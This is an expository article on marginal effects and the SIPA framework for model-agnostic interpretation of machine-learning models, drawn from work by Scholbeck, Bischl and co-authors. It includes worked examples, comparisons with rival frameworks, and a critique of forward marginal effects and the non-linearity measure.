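# Bernd Bischl and co-authors on marginal effects and the SIPA framework for interpreting machine-learning models

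## Marginal effects in econometrics and the problem of black-box models

A marginal effect is the amount by which a statistical model's prediction changes when one of its inputs changes. Economists, psychologists and medical researchers use marginal effects to describe a fitted model in plain statements, such as "one more year of age adds a quarter of a percentage point to the predicted risk of diabetes". Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues call marginal effects a mainstay of all three fields in the software paper *fmeffects* (2023), but machine learning developed mostly with other tools.

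Bernd Bischl, a statistician at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität (LMU) in Munich, co-wrote two papers that try to bring the traditions together. *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation* (Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many methods for explaining machine-learning models share the four steps in its title. *Marginal effects for non-linear prediction functions* (Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) reworks the economists' marginal effects for use on any predictive model.

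### Where coefficients stop working

A linear regression predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of its inputs, which machine-learning researchers call features:

prediction = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

The weights β are the coefficients. If a model of blood pressure has a coefficient of 0.5 for age, one extra year adds 0.5 to the prediction, whether the person is 20 or 70, and ten extra years add 5. One number describes the whole effect of age, and Scholbeck and colleagues consider this the ideal form of an interpretable effect.

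Even in linear regression, adding one term can stop the coefficient of age, β₁, from giving the full effect of one more year. If the model also contains age squared, with coefficient β₂, one more year changes the prediction by β₁ + β₂(2 × age + 1), which depends on the person's current age. If it contains the product of age and sex, the effect of a year differs between men and women.

Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, breaks the simple reading without any such extra terms. It computes the same weighted sum, known as the linear predictor and written η here, and then squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1:

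p = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

A coefficient is still a constant change in η, but η is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), and few people think in log odds. Williams (2012), in *Using the margins command to estimate and interpret adjusted predictions*, fitted such a model to data on 10,335 people from a US health survey, with diabetes as the outcome and race, sex and age as features. The coefficient of age was 0.059. Under this model, an otherwise average 20-year-old has a 0.6% chance of diabetes and an otherwise average 70-year-old an 11.0% chance. The same coefficient raises the probability by half a percentage point between the ages of 20 and 30, and by 4.6 points between 60 and 70.

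A random forest has no coefficients to interpret. It averages the outputs of many decision trees, each of which puts a case through a series of yes-or-no questions ("is age above 52?") to arrive at a number. Age may appear in hundreds of those questions, with different thresholds, and each question applies only to cases with particular answers to earlier questions about other features, so the forest has no single weight for age. Neural networks have weights, often a great many, but none of them can be interpreted as a regression coefficient. Researchers call such models black boxes. Scholbeck and colleagues return to the theory of marginal effects because, they point out, econometrics and psychology have themselves begun to rely on these models.

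### Two definitions of a marginal effect

The prediction function f is the rule a trained model uses to turn feature values into a prediction. Statisticians use the term "marginal effect" for two different quantities computed from f.

One type of marginal effect is the slope of the prediction function f at a given point with respect to one feature, with the other features fixed. In a logistic regression without squares or products of features, the slope for a feature with coefficient β is β × p × (1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. When no formula is available, a computer can approximate the slope by raising and lowering the feature by a tiny amount h and dividing the difference between the two predictions by 2h. Users then read the slope as the change in prediction per unit of the feature.

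The other is a discrete change. The analyst picks a step h (one year, say, or five kilograms), adds it to the feature, and subtracts the old prediction from the new one:

f(xⱼ + h, other features) − f(xⱼ, other features)

The discrete change is not divided by the step size, so it applies only to that particular step. For a category such as sex or region, a slope makes no sense. Analysts usually compare the prediction under a reference category with the prediction under each other category, so a feature with k categories yields k − 1 effects per person. For continuous features, Scholbeck and colleagues describe the derivative as the more common definition and the discrete change as often overlooked. The discrete change also goes by several names, which has not helped it become better known.

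In a linear model without squares or products of features, the slope equals the change in the prediction for a one-unit step. The two differ in a logistic regression, which a small example can show. The model has one feature x, with coefficient 1 and no constant term, so the linear predictor is x. The two observations are at x = 0 and x = −3.

At x = 0 the predicted probability is 0.5, so the slope is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.250. A unit step to x = 1 raises the probability to 0.731, a gain of 0.231. At x = −3 the probability is 0.047 and the slope is 0.045. A unit step to x = −2 raises the probability to 0.119, a gain of 0.072.

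| | Slope | Change for a unit step |
|---|---|---|
| Observation at x = 0 | 0.250 | 0.231 |
| Observation at x = −3 | 0.045 | 0.072 |
| Average of the two | 0.148 | 0.151 |

The logistic curve is steepest at 0 and flattens from there on, so the slope at 0 is larger than the change over the full step. At −3 the curve is still bending upwards, and the change over the step is more than 50% larger than the slope. These two differences have opposite signs and nearly cancel in the average, so an economist who reports only averages would hardly notice which definition the software had used. But a doctor interested in the patient at −3 would get 4.5 percentage points from the slope and 7.2 from the step.

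### Three ways to summarise

When a marginal effect differs from person to person, applied researchers have to decide whose effect to report. They usually do this in one of three ways, each of which works with either definition of a marginal effect.

The average marginal effect (AME) is the mean of the effects over all observations. The marginal effect at the means (MEM) is the effect for one artificial observation whose features are all set to their sample averages. The marginal effect at representative values (MER) is the effect at feature values the analyst chooses. In Scholbeck and colleagues' medical example, the AME is the average effect of age or body weight on disease risk, the MEM is the effect for a patient of average age and weight, and the MER is the effect for a patient whose age and weight the researcher specifies.

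The AME and the MEM can differ. In the two-point example, the mean of x is −1.5. The slope there is 0.149, almost the same as the average slope. But a unit step from −1.5 adds 0.195, well above the average increase of 0.151.

Williams works through the same choice on the diabetes data, for the difference in predicted risk between Black and white respondents. To get the AME, he predicts each person's risk as if they were white and again as if they were Black, subtracts the first from the second, and averages the 10,335 differences. The AME is 4.0 percentage points and the MEM is 2.9, but neither reflects how widely the individual differences vary, from 0.6 to 10.8 points. Much of this spread comes from age, with MERs of 0.6 points at age 20 and 8.8 points at age 70. The model contains no interaction between race and age, so the variation with age comes entirely from the S-shaped curve.

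Researchers have objected to both single-number summaries. The MEM describes a person who is 10.5% Black and 52.5% female, and no such person exists. The AME uses real people, but some researchers doubt that it helps to treat men as though they were women and vice versa. Williams reports that most authors seem to prefer the AME, but he thinks MERs will often be better than either, because any average hides differences between cases. He also writes that race must be the cause of the gap between the two hypothetical populations. This is true within the model, where the populations differ only in race, but it does not carry over to actual people if the model leaves out something relevant, such as income.

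Software has greatly influenced which summary people report. For a long time, users of the statistics package Stata could get only MEMs, because its mfx command computed nothing else. Stata 11 introduced the margins command, which uses everyone's observed values by default and so produces AMEs, with options for the other two summaries. It also removed a serious source of error. When Williams added age squared to the diabetes model and asked an older command, adjust, for the risk of an average 70-year-old, it set age to 70 but left age squared at its sample mean, as though the two were unrelated. The result was 37.3%, whereas margins, which keeps the two terms consistent, gave 10.3%.

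The manual entry for Stata's *margins* defines margins as statistics calculated from the predictions of a fitted model, at fixed values of some features and averaged over the rest. This definition doesn't require the model to have coefficients, so it also applies to the predictions of a random forest.

### The same idea in machine learning

An interpretation method is model-agnostic if it needs only a model's predictions. For example, raising every patient's weight by five kilograms and recording the new predictions works the same way for a logistic regression and a neural network. Reading off a coefficient is model-specific because it works only for models that have coefficients.

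Machine-learning researchers use interpretation methods to measure a feature's effect and its importance. A feature effect is the direction and size of the change in prediction when feature values change. For example, ten more years of age might raise a patient's predicted risk by four points. Marginal effects are feature effects. Feature importance is how much a feature matters to the model's predictions or accuracy, and it need not have a direction. One common way to measure the importance of age is to shuffle the ages among the patients and see how much worse the model's predictions become.

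Two kinds of plot for feature effects will matter later. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve follows one observation's prediction as one feature varies and the others stay fixed: a single patient's predicted risk, for example, as the analyst moves the patient's age from 20 to 80 and leaves weight and sex alone. Partial dependence is the average of the ICE curves over all observations, or in the example the average predicted risk if everyone were 20, then if everyone were 21, and so on. In symbols, for n observations and a feature value v:

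ICE for observation i: f(v, other features of i)

Partial dependence: (1/n) × the sum of the n ICE values at v

In his doctoral dissertation, *Bridging Gaps in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Scholbeck (2024) illustrates the pair with two random forests, each trained on 200 simulated data points with two features drawn uniformly between −5 and 5. In one simulation, the outcome is the sum of the features plus noise. The ICE curves for the first feature have similar shapes at different heights, and their average represents them all fairly. In the other, the outcome is the product of the features plus noise, and the curves go in different directions. If a model learned the product exactly, its ICE curves would rise wherever the second feature is positive and fall wherever it is negative. Their average would be close to flat, although the first feature affects nearly every prediction. An average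 marginal effect would be near zero for the same reason.

Despite the overlap, researchers in these fields have not always read each other's work. Scholbeck and colleagues noted in 2019 that other researchers had proposed "input gradients", including an average input gradient, as a new method for machine learning. These are essentially the derivative marginal effect and the AME.

### The authors and their reasons

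Christian Scholbeck is first author of both papers, and his co-authors on each are Giuseppe Casalicchio, Christoph Molnar, Christian Heumann and Bischl, who is listed fourth on both. The four co-authors were all at LMU when the first paper appeared. Both papers are also chapters of Scholbeck's dissertation, which Heumann and Bischl supervised, with Heumann as first examiner and Bischl as second. There is no good reason to credit the group's ideas to Bischl alone.

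Bischl holds the chair of Statistics and Data Science at LMU and co-directs the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), according to his biography at KI-Campus, a German learning platform. His 2013 doctoral thesis at Dortmund was on model and algorithm selection, and he develops both statistical methods and software. His group still works on interpretation. In July 2026, MCML announced that Timo Heiß had won a best student paper award for an analysis of sources of error in global feature effects.

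Bischl and his co-authors found the literature hard to follow because everyone used different notation, so they wrote the 2019 paper to provide a common vocabulary. The 2024 paper is more practical and is meant for scientists who have moved from regression to black-box models but still need to explain how a change in age or weight affects a prediction.

Scholbeck borrows three goals for explaining models from earlier work by Molnar and others. People explain models to justify decisions, especially unexpected ones, to improve the models by finding out when they fail, and to discover patterns in data too large to inspect by hand. A lecture in LMU Munich's *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a course from Bischl's research group, gives more concrete reasons: medical diagnosis and treatment recommendations, and European data-protection law, which requires explainable models for some applications.

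Bischl's public statements on black-box models are brief. A slide under his name in an LMU Munich deck states that machine-learning models are black boxes, so researchers should produce explanations to increase trust. In an earlier conversation for the university's magazine, he and his fellow director Thomas Seidl discussed why it is important to understand how computers reach their results, according to MCML's *Smarte Wesen* (2019). Trust is a slightly awkward goal because an explanation can also raise trust in a model that does not deserve it, so finding failures seems the safer aim.

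Scholbeck, writing alone, goes much further in the closing remarks of the dissertation. He expects machine learning to spread through most of life, and writes that understanding how trained machines operate will be instrumental in avoiding "adverse outcomes for humanity", because it lets people decide when to intervene and when not to use machine learning at all.

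## The 2019 framework: four steps shared by interpretation methods

By 2019 analysts could choose from about a dozen model-agnostic methods for interpreting a black-box model. In the SIPA paper, Scholbeck and colleagues analyzed these methods and concluded that they all follow the same four steps: sample data, change feature values, predict with the model, and combine the predictions. They posted the paper in April 2019 and presented it that September at a workshop of ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference.

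The paper contains no experiments. Its evidence is conceptual and consists of definitions rewritten in a single notation and two diagrams that assign each method's computations to the four steps. Readers can check this evidence by redoing the assignments.

Molnar had the initial idea, with feedback from Casalicchio, according to the statement of contributions in Scholbeck's dissertation. Scholbeck, who had already broken down three methods in his master's thesis, worked out the others and drafted the paper. Bischl and the other co-authors helped revise it.

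### What happens at each step

**Sampling** means choosing the observations to work with. Scholbeck and colleagues say this saves computing time, because ICE curves for 200 randomly chosen patients take much less time to compute than curves for 200,000. Molnar (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning*, describes the step more broadly as drawing data from the process that generates them. This description seems better because the choice of observations also affects the answer. The average marginal effect of age among hospital patients can differ from the average in the general population, even under the same model.

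The group calls **intervention** the crucial step. The analyst replaces feature values with values that occur in the data or with new ones. Partial dependence usually gives every patient an age that some patient in the data has, whereas a marginal effect adds a small amount to each patient's own age.

**Prediction** means running the trained model on the altered data. This needs a finished model, so model-agnostic methods always come after training.

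**Aggregation** turns the predictions into an explanation by subtracting them, averaging them or doing something more elaborate. This step often combines results for single observations into a result for the whole data set.

### Three observations worked by hand

Suppose a model multiplies two features, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂, and the data consist of the observations (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3). We sample all three. For the intervention, we give each observation every value of x₁ that occurs in the data, which produces nine combinations. The model then computes a prediction for each combination.

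| Observation | Original prediction | x₁ set to 0 | x₁ set to 1 | x₁ set to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 2) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| (2, 3) | 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Average | 2.67 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The last three numbers for each observation are its ICE curve. Averaging each column gives 0, 2 and 4, the partial dependence on x₁.

For a derivative marginal effect, the intervention raises and lowers x₁ slightly, say by 0.1. The predictions for (2, 3) become 6.3 and 5.7, and their difference divided by 0.2 is 3. The other two observations have slopes of 1 and 2, so the average marginal effect is 2.

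Accumulated local effects (ALE) are an alternative to partial dependence for dependent features. The method divides a feature's range into intervals and moves each observation only between the ends of its own interval. It averages the changes in prediction within each interval and adds up these averages from left to right. With intervals from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, the first two observations share an interval, and their predictions change by 1 and 2, or 1.5 on average. The observation (2, 3) is alone in the other interval, and its prediction changes by 3. The accumulated effects are therefore 0, 1.5 and 4.5, before the method subtracts a constant to centre the curve. The curve is steeper on the right than the partial dependence curve because only the observation with the largest x₂ contributes there.

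A Shapley value divides one prediction among the features the way game theorists divide a payout among players. It is the average amount a feature adds when it joins each possible group of other features. In Scholbeck and colleagues' version, features in the group keep their values and the method averages over the rest, so each group's payout is a point on a partial dependence function minus the average prediction. For (2, 3), we start from the average prediction of 2.67. Fixing only x₁ gives 4, fixing only x₂ gives 3, and fixing both gives 6. So x₁ adds 1.33 if it joins first and 3 if it joins second, and its Shapley value is the mean, 2.17. The value for x₂ is 1.17. The two values add up to the difference between 2.67 and 6.

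LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, replaces the black box near one observation with a simple model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin describe the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It creates new points, weights them by their closeness to the observation, and fits the simple model to the black box's predictions. A small imitation of this for (1, 2) uses the four points at which each feature is 0.5 higher or lower, with equal weights because they are equally far away. A linear regression on the four predictions has a slope of 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, and these slopes are the explanation. The SIPA paper's description of LIME as changing one feature while the others stay constant is too narrow, because the original method drops a random number of features at once.

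### From effects to importance

Scholbeck and colleagues extend the framework to feature importance by changing the final step, aggregation. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy proposed a variance-based importance measure, the standard deviation of the partial dependence values, reasoning that a feature with a flat curve has little effect on the predictions. This measure adds one computation to the aggregation step. For partial dependence values of 0, 2 and 4, the standard deviation is 2.

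Other measures, based on performance, also need the true outcomes. They aggregate the predictions into a loss, which measures how wrong the model is. If the true outcomes in the example equal the original predictions, the mean squared error is 0. Shuffling x₁ from (0, 1, 2) to (2, 0, 1) changes the predictions to 2, 0 and 3. The errors are then 2, −2 and −3, so the mean squared error rises to 17/3, or about 5.67. This increase is the permutation feature importance of x₁.

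A different shuffle would give a different number. Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl had earlier proposed substituting every observed value of a feature into each observation and recording the change in loss. The resulting curves correspond to ICE and partial dependence curves, with losses in place of predictions. Across all nine combinations in the table, the average increase is 6.44, which is also the average over every possible shuffle. The same three authors also defined a Shapley version of importance, in which the payout is a change in performance.

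### What the framework would exclude

Scholbeck and colleagues call LIME a special case because it trains a second model. They count this training as aggregation, since it condenses data into a function. This is reasonable, but by that standard almost any computation on the predictions is an aggregation. A model-agnostic method has access only to inputs and predictions, so it has to choose some inputs, obtain the predictions and compute something from them. The claim that all such methods share these steps is therefore close to true by definition. Even an ordinary accuracy score on test data lacks only the intervention, and Scholbeck and colleagues allow predictions on unaltered data when they discuss importance.

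The framework excludes methods that examine a model's internals, such as finding the images that most strongly activate a neuron. It also excludes methods that retrain the model without a feature and compare the results, because they evaluate several models rather than one.

Counterfactual explanations are harder to fit into SIPA. A counterfactual is a copy of an observation with small changes that produce a substantially different prediction, such as a patient's record with the weight lowered just enough to take the patient out of the high-risk group. Molnar helped to develop a method that treats the search for counterfactuals as an optimisation problem. Optimisers typically use earlier predictions to choose the next candidate, so they repeat the intervention and prediction steps many times, and SIPA as written has no loop. The 2019 paper was meant to cover all model-agnostic techniques,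 but in his dissertation Molnar claims only that most of them follow SIPA.

The framework is still useful as a vocabulary. An analyst can use it to see, for example, that two methods differ only in their intervention, but not to decide which intervention is right.

### The mistake about FIRM

One claim in the paper goes further than sorting methods into steps. It concerns the feature importance ranking measure (FIRM), which Zien, Krämer and colleagues (2009), in *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure*, defined in two stages. We take the average prediction among observations that share a value of the feature, and then the standard deviation of these averages across values. Scholbeck and colleagues state that the average is equivalent to partial dependence, and conclude that FIRM is the same as Greenwell's measure. With E for the expected value, the two averages for x₁ are:

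FIRM: E[f(x₁, x₂) given that x₁ = v]

Partial dependence: E[f(v, x₂)] over everyone's x₂

Unlike partial dependence, FIRM averages only over the observations that actually have the value v, and their other features may be unusual. The two averages agree if x₁ is independent of the other features, but generally differ otherwise.

Each of the three observations has a different value of x₁ (0, 1 and 2), so the conditional averages are the original predictions, 0, 2 and 6. Their standard deviation is 3.06, compared with 2 for partial dependence. In these data x₂ rises with x₁, so FIRM attributes part of the effect of x₂ to x₁.

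Zien and colleagues wanted exactly this. They criticised an older measure based on derivatives because it missed indirect effects, in which a change in one feature comes with a change in another. Take a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ whose features are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation ρ. Their formula then gives:

FIRM of x₁ = |w₁ + ρw₂|

The standard deviation of partial dependence is |w₁|. If w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1 and the correlation is 0.8, the model does not use x₁, and the importance of x₁ is 0 by partial dependence but 0.8 by FIRM. An auditor looking for indirect discrimination might want the FIRM value, since a model can disadvantage a group through a correlated feature without using group membership. To find out which inputs the model uses, an engineer needs the partial dependence value.

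The mistake also affects FIRM's place in the framework. FIRM's conditional averages come from predictions on unaltered data, so in principle it needs no intervention step.

### Other attempts at unification

Lundberg and Lee (2017) had tried to bring interpretation methods together before the SIPA paper. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* introduced SHAP, which gives each feature an importance value for a single prediction. They defined a class of additive importance measures and proved that only one solution in the class has a certain set of desirable properties. Scholbeck and colleagues objected that SHAP deals only with Shapley values and their variants. This somewhat understates its scope, because Lundberg and Lee also connected LIME and several methods for neural networks to their class. Although they proved more than the SIPA paper did, their framework covers less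 because it excludes partial dependence curves and marginal effects.

A year after SIPA, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) proposed its most direct rival in *Explaining by Removing*. They described 26 methods by three choices: how a method removes features from the model, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises each feature's influence. Permutation importance, for example, removes a feature by drawing its values from their overall distribution, examines the loss over the whole data set, and summarises influence by removing one feature at a time. They call their framework the broadest unifying theory yet and do not cite the SIPA paper.

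Covert and colleagues classify LIME's additive model as a way of summarising, which supports the earlier decision to call its surrogate model an aggregation. They also show that several other summaries are equivalent to fitting such a model with particular weights. They are much more precise than SIPA on FIRM's problem, because they distinguish between averaging over the overall distribution of the removed features and averaging over their distribution given the features that remain. They prove that only the conditional version is consistent with the standard axioms of probability, but concede that it can give importance to features the model does not use.

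Because the three choices are independent, they could also combine them to build more than 60 new methods, which they compared in experiments. On breast cancer data, they ranked genes by each method and trained new models on the top 1 to 20 genes. Shapley values did best overall when a surrogate model was used to remove features. The SIPA paper alone isn't enough to run such a comparison, because its "aggregation" step does not specify a list of options. But the 26 methods do not include ICE, partial dependence, ALE or marginal effects. SIPA still suits marginal effects better, because they involve changing a feature, such as adding a year to a patient's age, rather than removing it.

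Later frameworks have mostly taken the more mathematical approach. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024), Fumagalli and colleagues cover perturbation methods, gradient methods and importance measures based on variance or performance, and prove several theorems. *GRANITE* (2026) summarises their scheme as including a choice between masking a feature with a fixed baseline, the overall distribution or the conditional distribution. FIRM and the standard deviation of partial dependence would differ on this choice.

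Researchers still disagree about whether to start from axioms. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider the usual axioms too restrictive. They define attributions for the simplest models, build up to more complex ones, and recover several existing methods. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, compare methods axiom by axiom and trace common failures to the methods' assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions, because an attribution has meaning only relative to them.

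### What the group built on it

The framework's most concrete product is iml, a package for the programming language R. It came out in 2018, so the group was using the idea before publishing it. Every method in iml inherits from a common template, which requires the programmer to supply an intervention and an aggregation. A separate component obtains predictions from models built with several popular R libraries, and users choose the sample. The package includes partial dependence, ALE, permutation importance, Shapley values and LIME. This shared design is probably the best evidence that the four steps are useful, because programmers could reuse parts of one method in another.

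Molnar, König and colleagues, including Scholbeck and Bischl, reviewed common failures of interpretation methods in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020). They reason that methods which manipulate data and probe the model in similar ways will share many pitfalls. Analysts may explain a model that predicts badly on new data, overlook interactions or dependence between features, or mistake a feature's effect on the prediction for a causal effect in the real world. Switching from one SIPA method to another does not necessarily avoid these problems.

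In a 2023 position paper, Scholbeck, Bischl and others argued that interpretable machine learning is a form of sensitivity analysis. Engineers and environmental scientists have used sensitivity analysis since the 1970s and 1980s to find out how the inputs of a complex model affect its output. A hydrologist who varies the rainfall in a river model and records the simulated flow does much the same as an analyst who varies age in a risk model. The position paper also covers topics outside SIPA, such as the effect of training settings on a model's performance. The authors hoped researchers in the two fields would stop reinventing each other's methods.

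The same year, Scholbeck, Henri Funk and Casalicchio adapted the four steps to clustering, without Bischl. A clustering algorithm sorts observations into groups and has no outcome to predict, so the three replaced prediction with reassignment. An analyst might shuffle patients' ages, reassign each patient to one of the existing groups, and count how many change group. Scholbeck acknowledges that researchers have not yet evaluated the method well enough to know how effective it is in practice.

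He is also modest about SIPA itself, calling it a first step towards a general theory of model-agnostic interpretation. He writes that SIPA and the pitfalls paper still lack a comprehensive mathematical framework and an axiomatic base, and that the position paper only lays a foundation for such a framework. One possible axiom he mentions is sensitivity, which requires that an input get an attribution of zero if the model does not depend on it. The standard deviation of partial dependence satisfies this axiom but FIRM violates it, so checking this axiom alone would have revealed the mistaken equation in the 2019 paper.

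## Forward marginal effects: definition, proofs and the case against derivatives

In 2019, Scholbeck and colleagues fitted marginal effects into the SIPA framework but still defined them as derivatives, computed from a tiny step in each direction. In the 2024 paper, Scholbeck and colleagues dropped the backward step and the division by the step size. They defined the forward marginal effect (FME) as the change in prediction when one or more features change by a chosen step.

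### One definition for numbers and categories

For a single numerical feature, the FME is the discrete change already known from econometrics. If several features change, each moves by its own step at the same time:

FME = f(x₁ + h₁, …, xₛ + hₛ, other features) − f(x₁, …, xₛ, other features)

The effect of a joint step can differ from the sum of the effects of the separate steps. Take the model x₁ × x₂ and the observation (1, 2), whose prediction is 2. Raising x₁ by 1 adds 2 and raising x₂ by 1 adds 1, but raising both adds 4, since the new prediction is 2 × 3. The extra 1 comes from the interaction. The result is one number no matter how many features change, so analysts can study changes in three or more features at once, which they could not plot as ICE curves.

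For a categorical feature, the analyst picks a category c and switches the observation to it:

FME = f(c, other features) − f(observed category, other features)

Econometricians usually set every observation to a common reference category first. The two versions can give quite different averages. Suppose a model predicts 100 bicycle rentals for a sunny day, 80 for a cloudy day and 40 for a rainy day, and the data contain one day of each kind, otherwise identical.

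| Effect of rain | Sunny day | Cloudy day | Rainy day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Econometric version, from sunny to rainy | −60 | −60 | −60 | −60 |
| FME, from observed weather to rainy | −60 | −40 | 0 | −33 |

The *fmeffects* software leaves out days that were already rainy, because its developers want the effect of a change in the weather. The average is then −50. The drawback is that the averages for rain and sunshine describe different sets of days, since the first omits rainy days and the second omits sunny ones. The econometric version uses the same days for both, but it treats the cloudy day as if it had started out sunny. The 2024 paper calls c, the category where the change ends, the "reference category", whereas econometricians use that term for the category where the change begins.

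A forward marginal effect can combine numerical and categorical changes. A doctor could ask how a patient's predicted risk changes if the patient ages by five years and stops smoking.

In SIPA terms, the analyst samples observations, adds the steps or switches the categories, predicts before and after this change, and subtracts. The mean of the differences is the AME. Counterfactual explanations work in the opposite direction, starting from the desired prediction.

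### The argument over derivatives

For f(x) = x², the slope at x = 0.5 is 2x = 1, so someone who reads it as the effect of one more unit expects the prediction to rise by 1. It rises by 2, from 0.25 to 2.25. Scholbeck and colleagues draw a curve on which this error is almost as large as the actual change. They point out that an analyst can compute a slope without choosing a step, but most people interpret it by imagining one. The FME is computed with a chosen step and, for any prediction function, gives the exact change in prediction over that step.

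Derivatives work less well for decision trees and random forests, whose predictions are constant between thresholds, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. If a tree predicts a 4% risk below age 52 and 9% from 52 on, the slope for a 50-year-old is zero, but a step of five years adds five percentage points. Numerical approximation does not help. For a patient exactly at the threshold, moving age by 0.001 years in each direction and dividing the change in predicted risk by 0.002 gives a "slope" of 2,500 percentage points per year. The FME has a milder form of the problem. A one-year step from age 50 also gives zero, so the analyst has to choose a step large enough to cross some thresholds.

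In a 2022 preprint of the paper, Scholbeck and colleagues argued for abandoning derivatives altogether. The published abstract no longer includes this demand, but Scholbeck still writes in his dissertation that the FME makes other definitions obsolete.

The case against derivatives goes too far. A derivative is a correct rate of change at a point, and the mistake is to read it as the effect of a one-unit change. If the model predicts x², using the slope to estimate the change over a step of h gives an error of exactly h². At x = 0.5, a step of 0.1 changes the prediction by 0.11, and the slope gives 0.10, which is close enough for most purposes. An economist who wants to know whether producing slightly more would raise profit needs the slope. The slope also describes the model near an actual observation, whereas a large step may lead to feature values for which the model had no training data.

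Econometricians know about the unit problem. *Slopes*, a chapter of the book that accompanies Vincent Arel-Bundock's marginaleffects software, warns that reading a slope as the effect of a one-unit change is an approximation for small changes, and may be poor if the function is non-linear or the feature has a small scale. The chapter still uses this reading in its example, a logistic regression of whether people went to a test centre to learn their HIV status, with distance and a cash incentive as features. For someone with the incentive at distance 1, the slope is −0.069, which the chapter interprets as a fall of about 6.9 percentage points per unit of distance, with a reminder that this is a linear approximation. The printed coefficients imply that moving that person from distance 1 to distance 2 lowers the predicted probability from 81.9% to 77.2%, a fall of 4.7 points. The slope overstates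 the unit effect by almost half, even in a standard logistic regression.

Some machine-learning researchers have also kept the derivative. In *NIMO*, Xu, Negri and Roth (2025) propose a neural network built around a linear model, in which each coefficient β gets a correction that depends on the other features. They define marginal effects as derivatives and summarise them by the marginal effect at the means. Citing the 2024 paper, they accept that this summary can misrepresent highly non-linear functions. They defend it for their own kind of model because every correction is zero when the other features are at their means, so the effect there is exactly β.

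The defence works at the means, where even a large step changes the prediction by β times the step, but it is of little use for observations away from the means. In Xu and colleagues' toy function, x₁ has a coefficient of 3. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 7.4 to the outcome if x₂ is 0.5, and subtracts 1.4 if x₂ is −0.5. A user who knew only the coefficient would get the direction wrong in the second case.

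### Measuring how straight the step is

The FME can also miss changes in the prediction, because it compares only the two ends of a step. For the function x², a step from −0.5 to 0.5 has an FME of zero, although the prediction falls to 0 and rises again along the way. The slope of −1 at the starting point would at least show the initial fall.

Scholbeck and colleagues add a non-linearity measure (NLM), which scores how closely the prediction follows a straight line along the step. In their example, adding ten years to a patient's age raises the predicted diabetes risk by 5%. If the NLM is near 1, a reader can assume that five years would add about 2.5%.

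To compute it, let t be the fraction of the step completed, from 0 to 1. The straight line between the two ends, called the secant, has the value f(x) + t × FME. Write m for the average prediction along the step. Then:

A = average over t of [f(x + th) − secant]²

B = average over t of [f(x + th) − m]²

NLM = 1 − A/B

This has the same form as R², the usual measure of fit in regression, which compares a model's squared errors with those of predicting the mean. The NLM has no lower limit because the secant must pass through both end points and can therefore fit worse than the mean, whereas a least-squares line with an intercept never does so on the data it was fitted to. The group considered simpler measures, such as the squared gap A alone, but these depend on the units of the prediction.

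Suppose the prediction is x² and x goes from 0.5 to 1.5. With x = 0.5 + t, where t goes from 0 to 1, the prediction is 0.25 + t + t² and the secant is 0.25 + 2t. The gap between them is t² − t, and its average square is 1/30, or about 0.033. The average prediction is 1.083, and the average squared deviation from it is 0.339. The NLM is 1 − 0.033/0.339, or about 0.90.

| Prediction along the step | FME | NLM |
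|---|---|---|
| x² from 0.5 to 1.5 | 2 | 0.90 |
| x² from −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 | −5.00 |
| A single jump of 1, halfway along | 1 | 0.67 |
| A single jump of 1, a tenth of the way along | 1 | −1.70 |
| Constant | 0 | undefined |

Scholbeck and colleagues suggest treating any step with an NLM below 0 as non-linear. In their own examples, they count a step as linear if its NLM is at least 0.9. They call this threshold very high and chose it to leave a margin of safety, but they admit that the right value is debatable. The first step in the table just meets it. Yet for half of that step, the secant gives an increase of 1 when the actual increase is 0.75, so the interpolation is a third too high. Anyone who needs accurate interpolation can set a stricter threshold or compute the FME for the smaller step.

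The measure suits smooth functions better than trees. For a single jump at a fraction a of the way along the step, the formula reduces to:

NLM = 2 − 1 / (3a(1 − a))

The NLM depends only on the jump's position, not its size. A jump anywhere between about 21% and 79% of the way along the step gives a positive NLM, even though the prediction never rises gradually. If the model is constant along the step, A and B are both zero and the NLM is undefined, although the secant fits perfectly. Flat stretches are common in tree models and were the group's reason for rejecting derivatives for those models.

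When several features change, the NLM is computed along the straight path on which they all change in proportion. A patient who ages five years while steadily gaining five kilograms follows this path, but one who gains all the weight in the first year does not, and the NLM need not apply to that patient. Using a single path simplifies the computation because the integral is only over t, however many features change.

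### What the group proved

The proofs in the 2024 paper are short and mostly rearrange definitions. The first result is **additive recovery**: parts of the model that do not involve the changed features cancel out. With f = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₃, a step of h in x₁ gives:

FME = (x₁ + h)² − x₁² + hx₂

The feature x₃ has disappeared, while x₂ remains because it interacts with x₁. Derivatives also have this property, so it is no reason to prefer the FME. The printed proof for several features omits interactions between the changed features and the others. This gap is harmless because the theorem allows terms that depend on the changed features to remain.

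An FME equals the difference between two points on an observation's ICE curve, which follows directly from the definition of the curve.

The corresponding result for averages requires the model to be linear in the changed features. The AME then equals the difference between two points on the partial dependence curve. In the earlier three-observation example with the model x₁ × x₂, both are 2 for a unit step in x₁.

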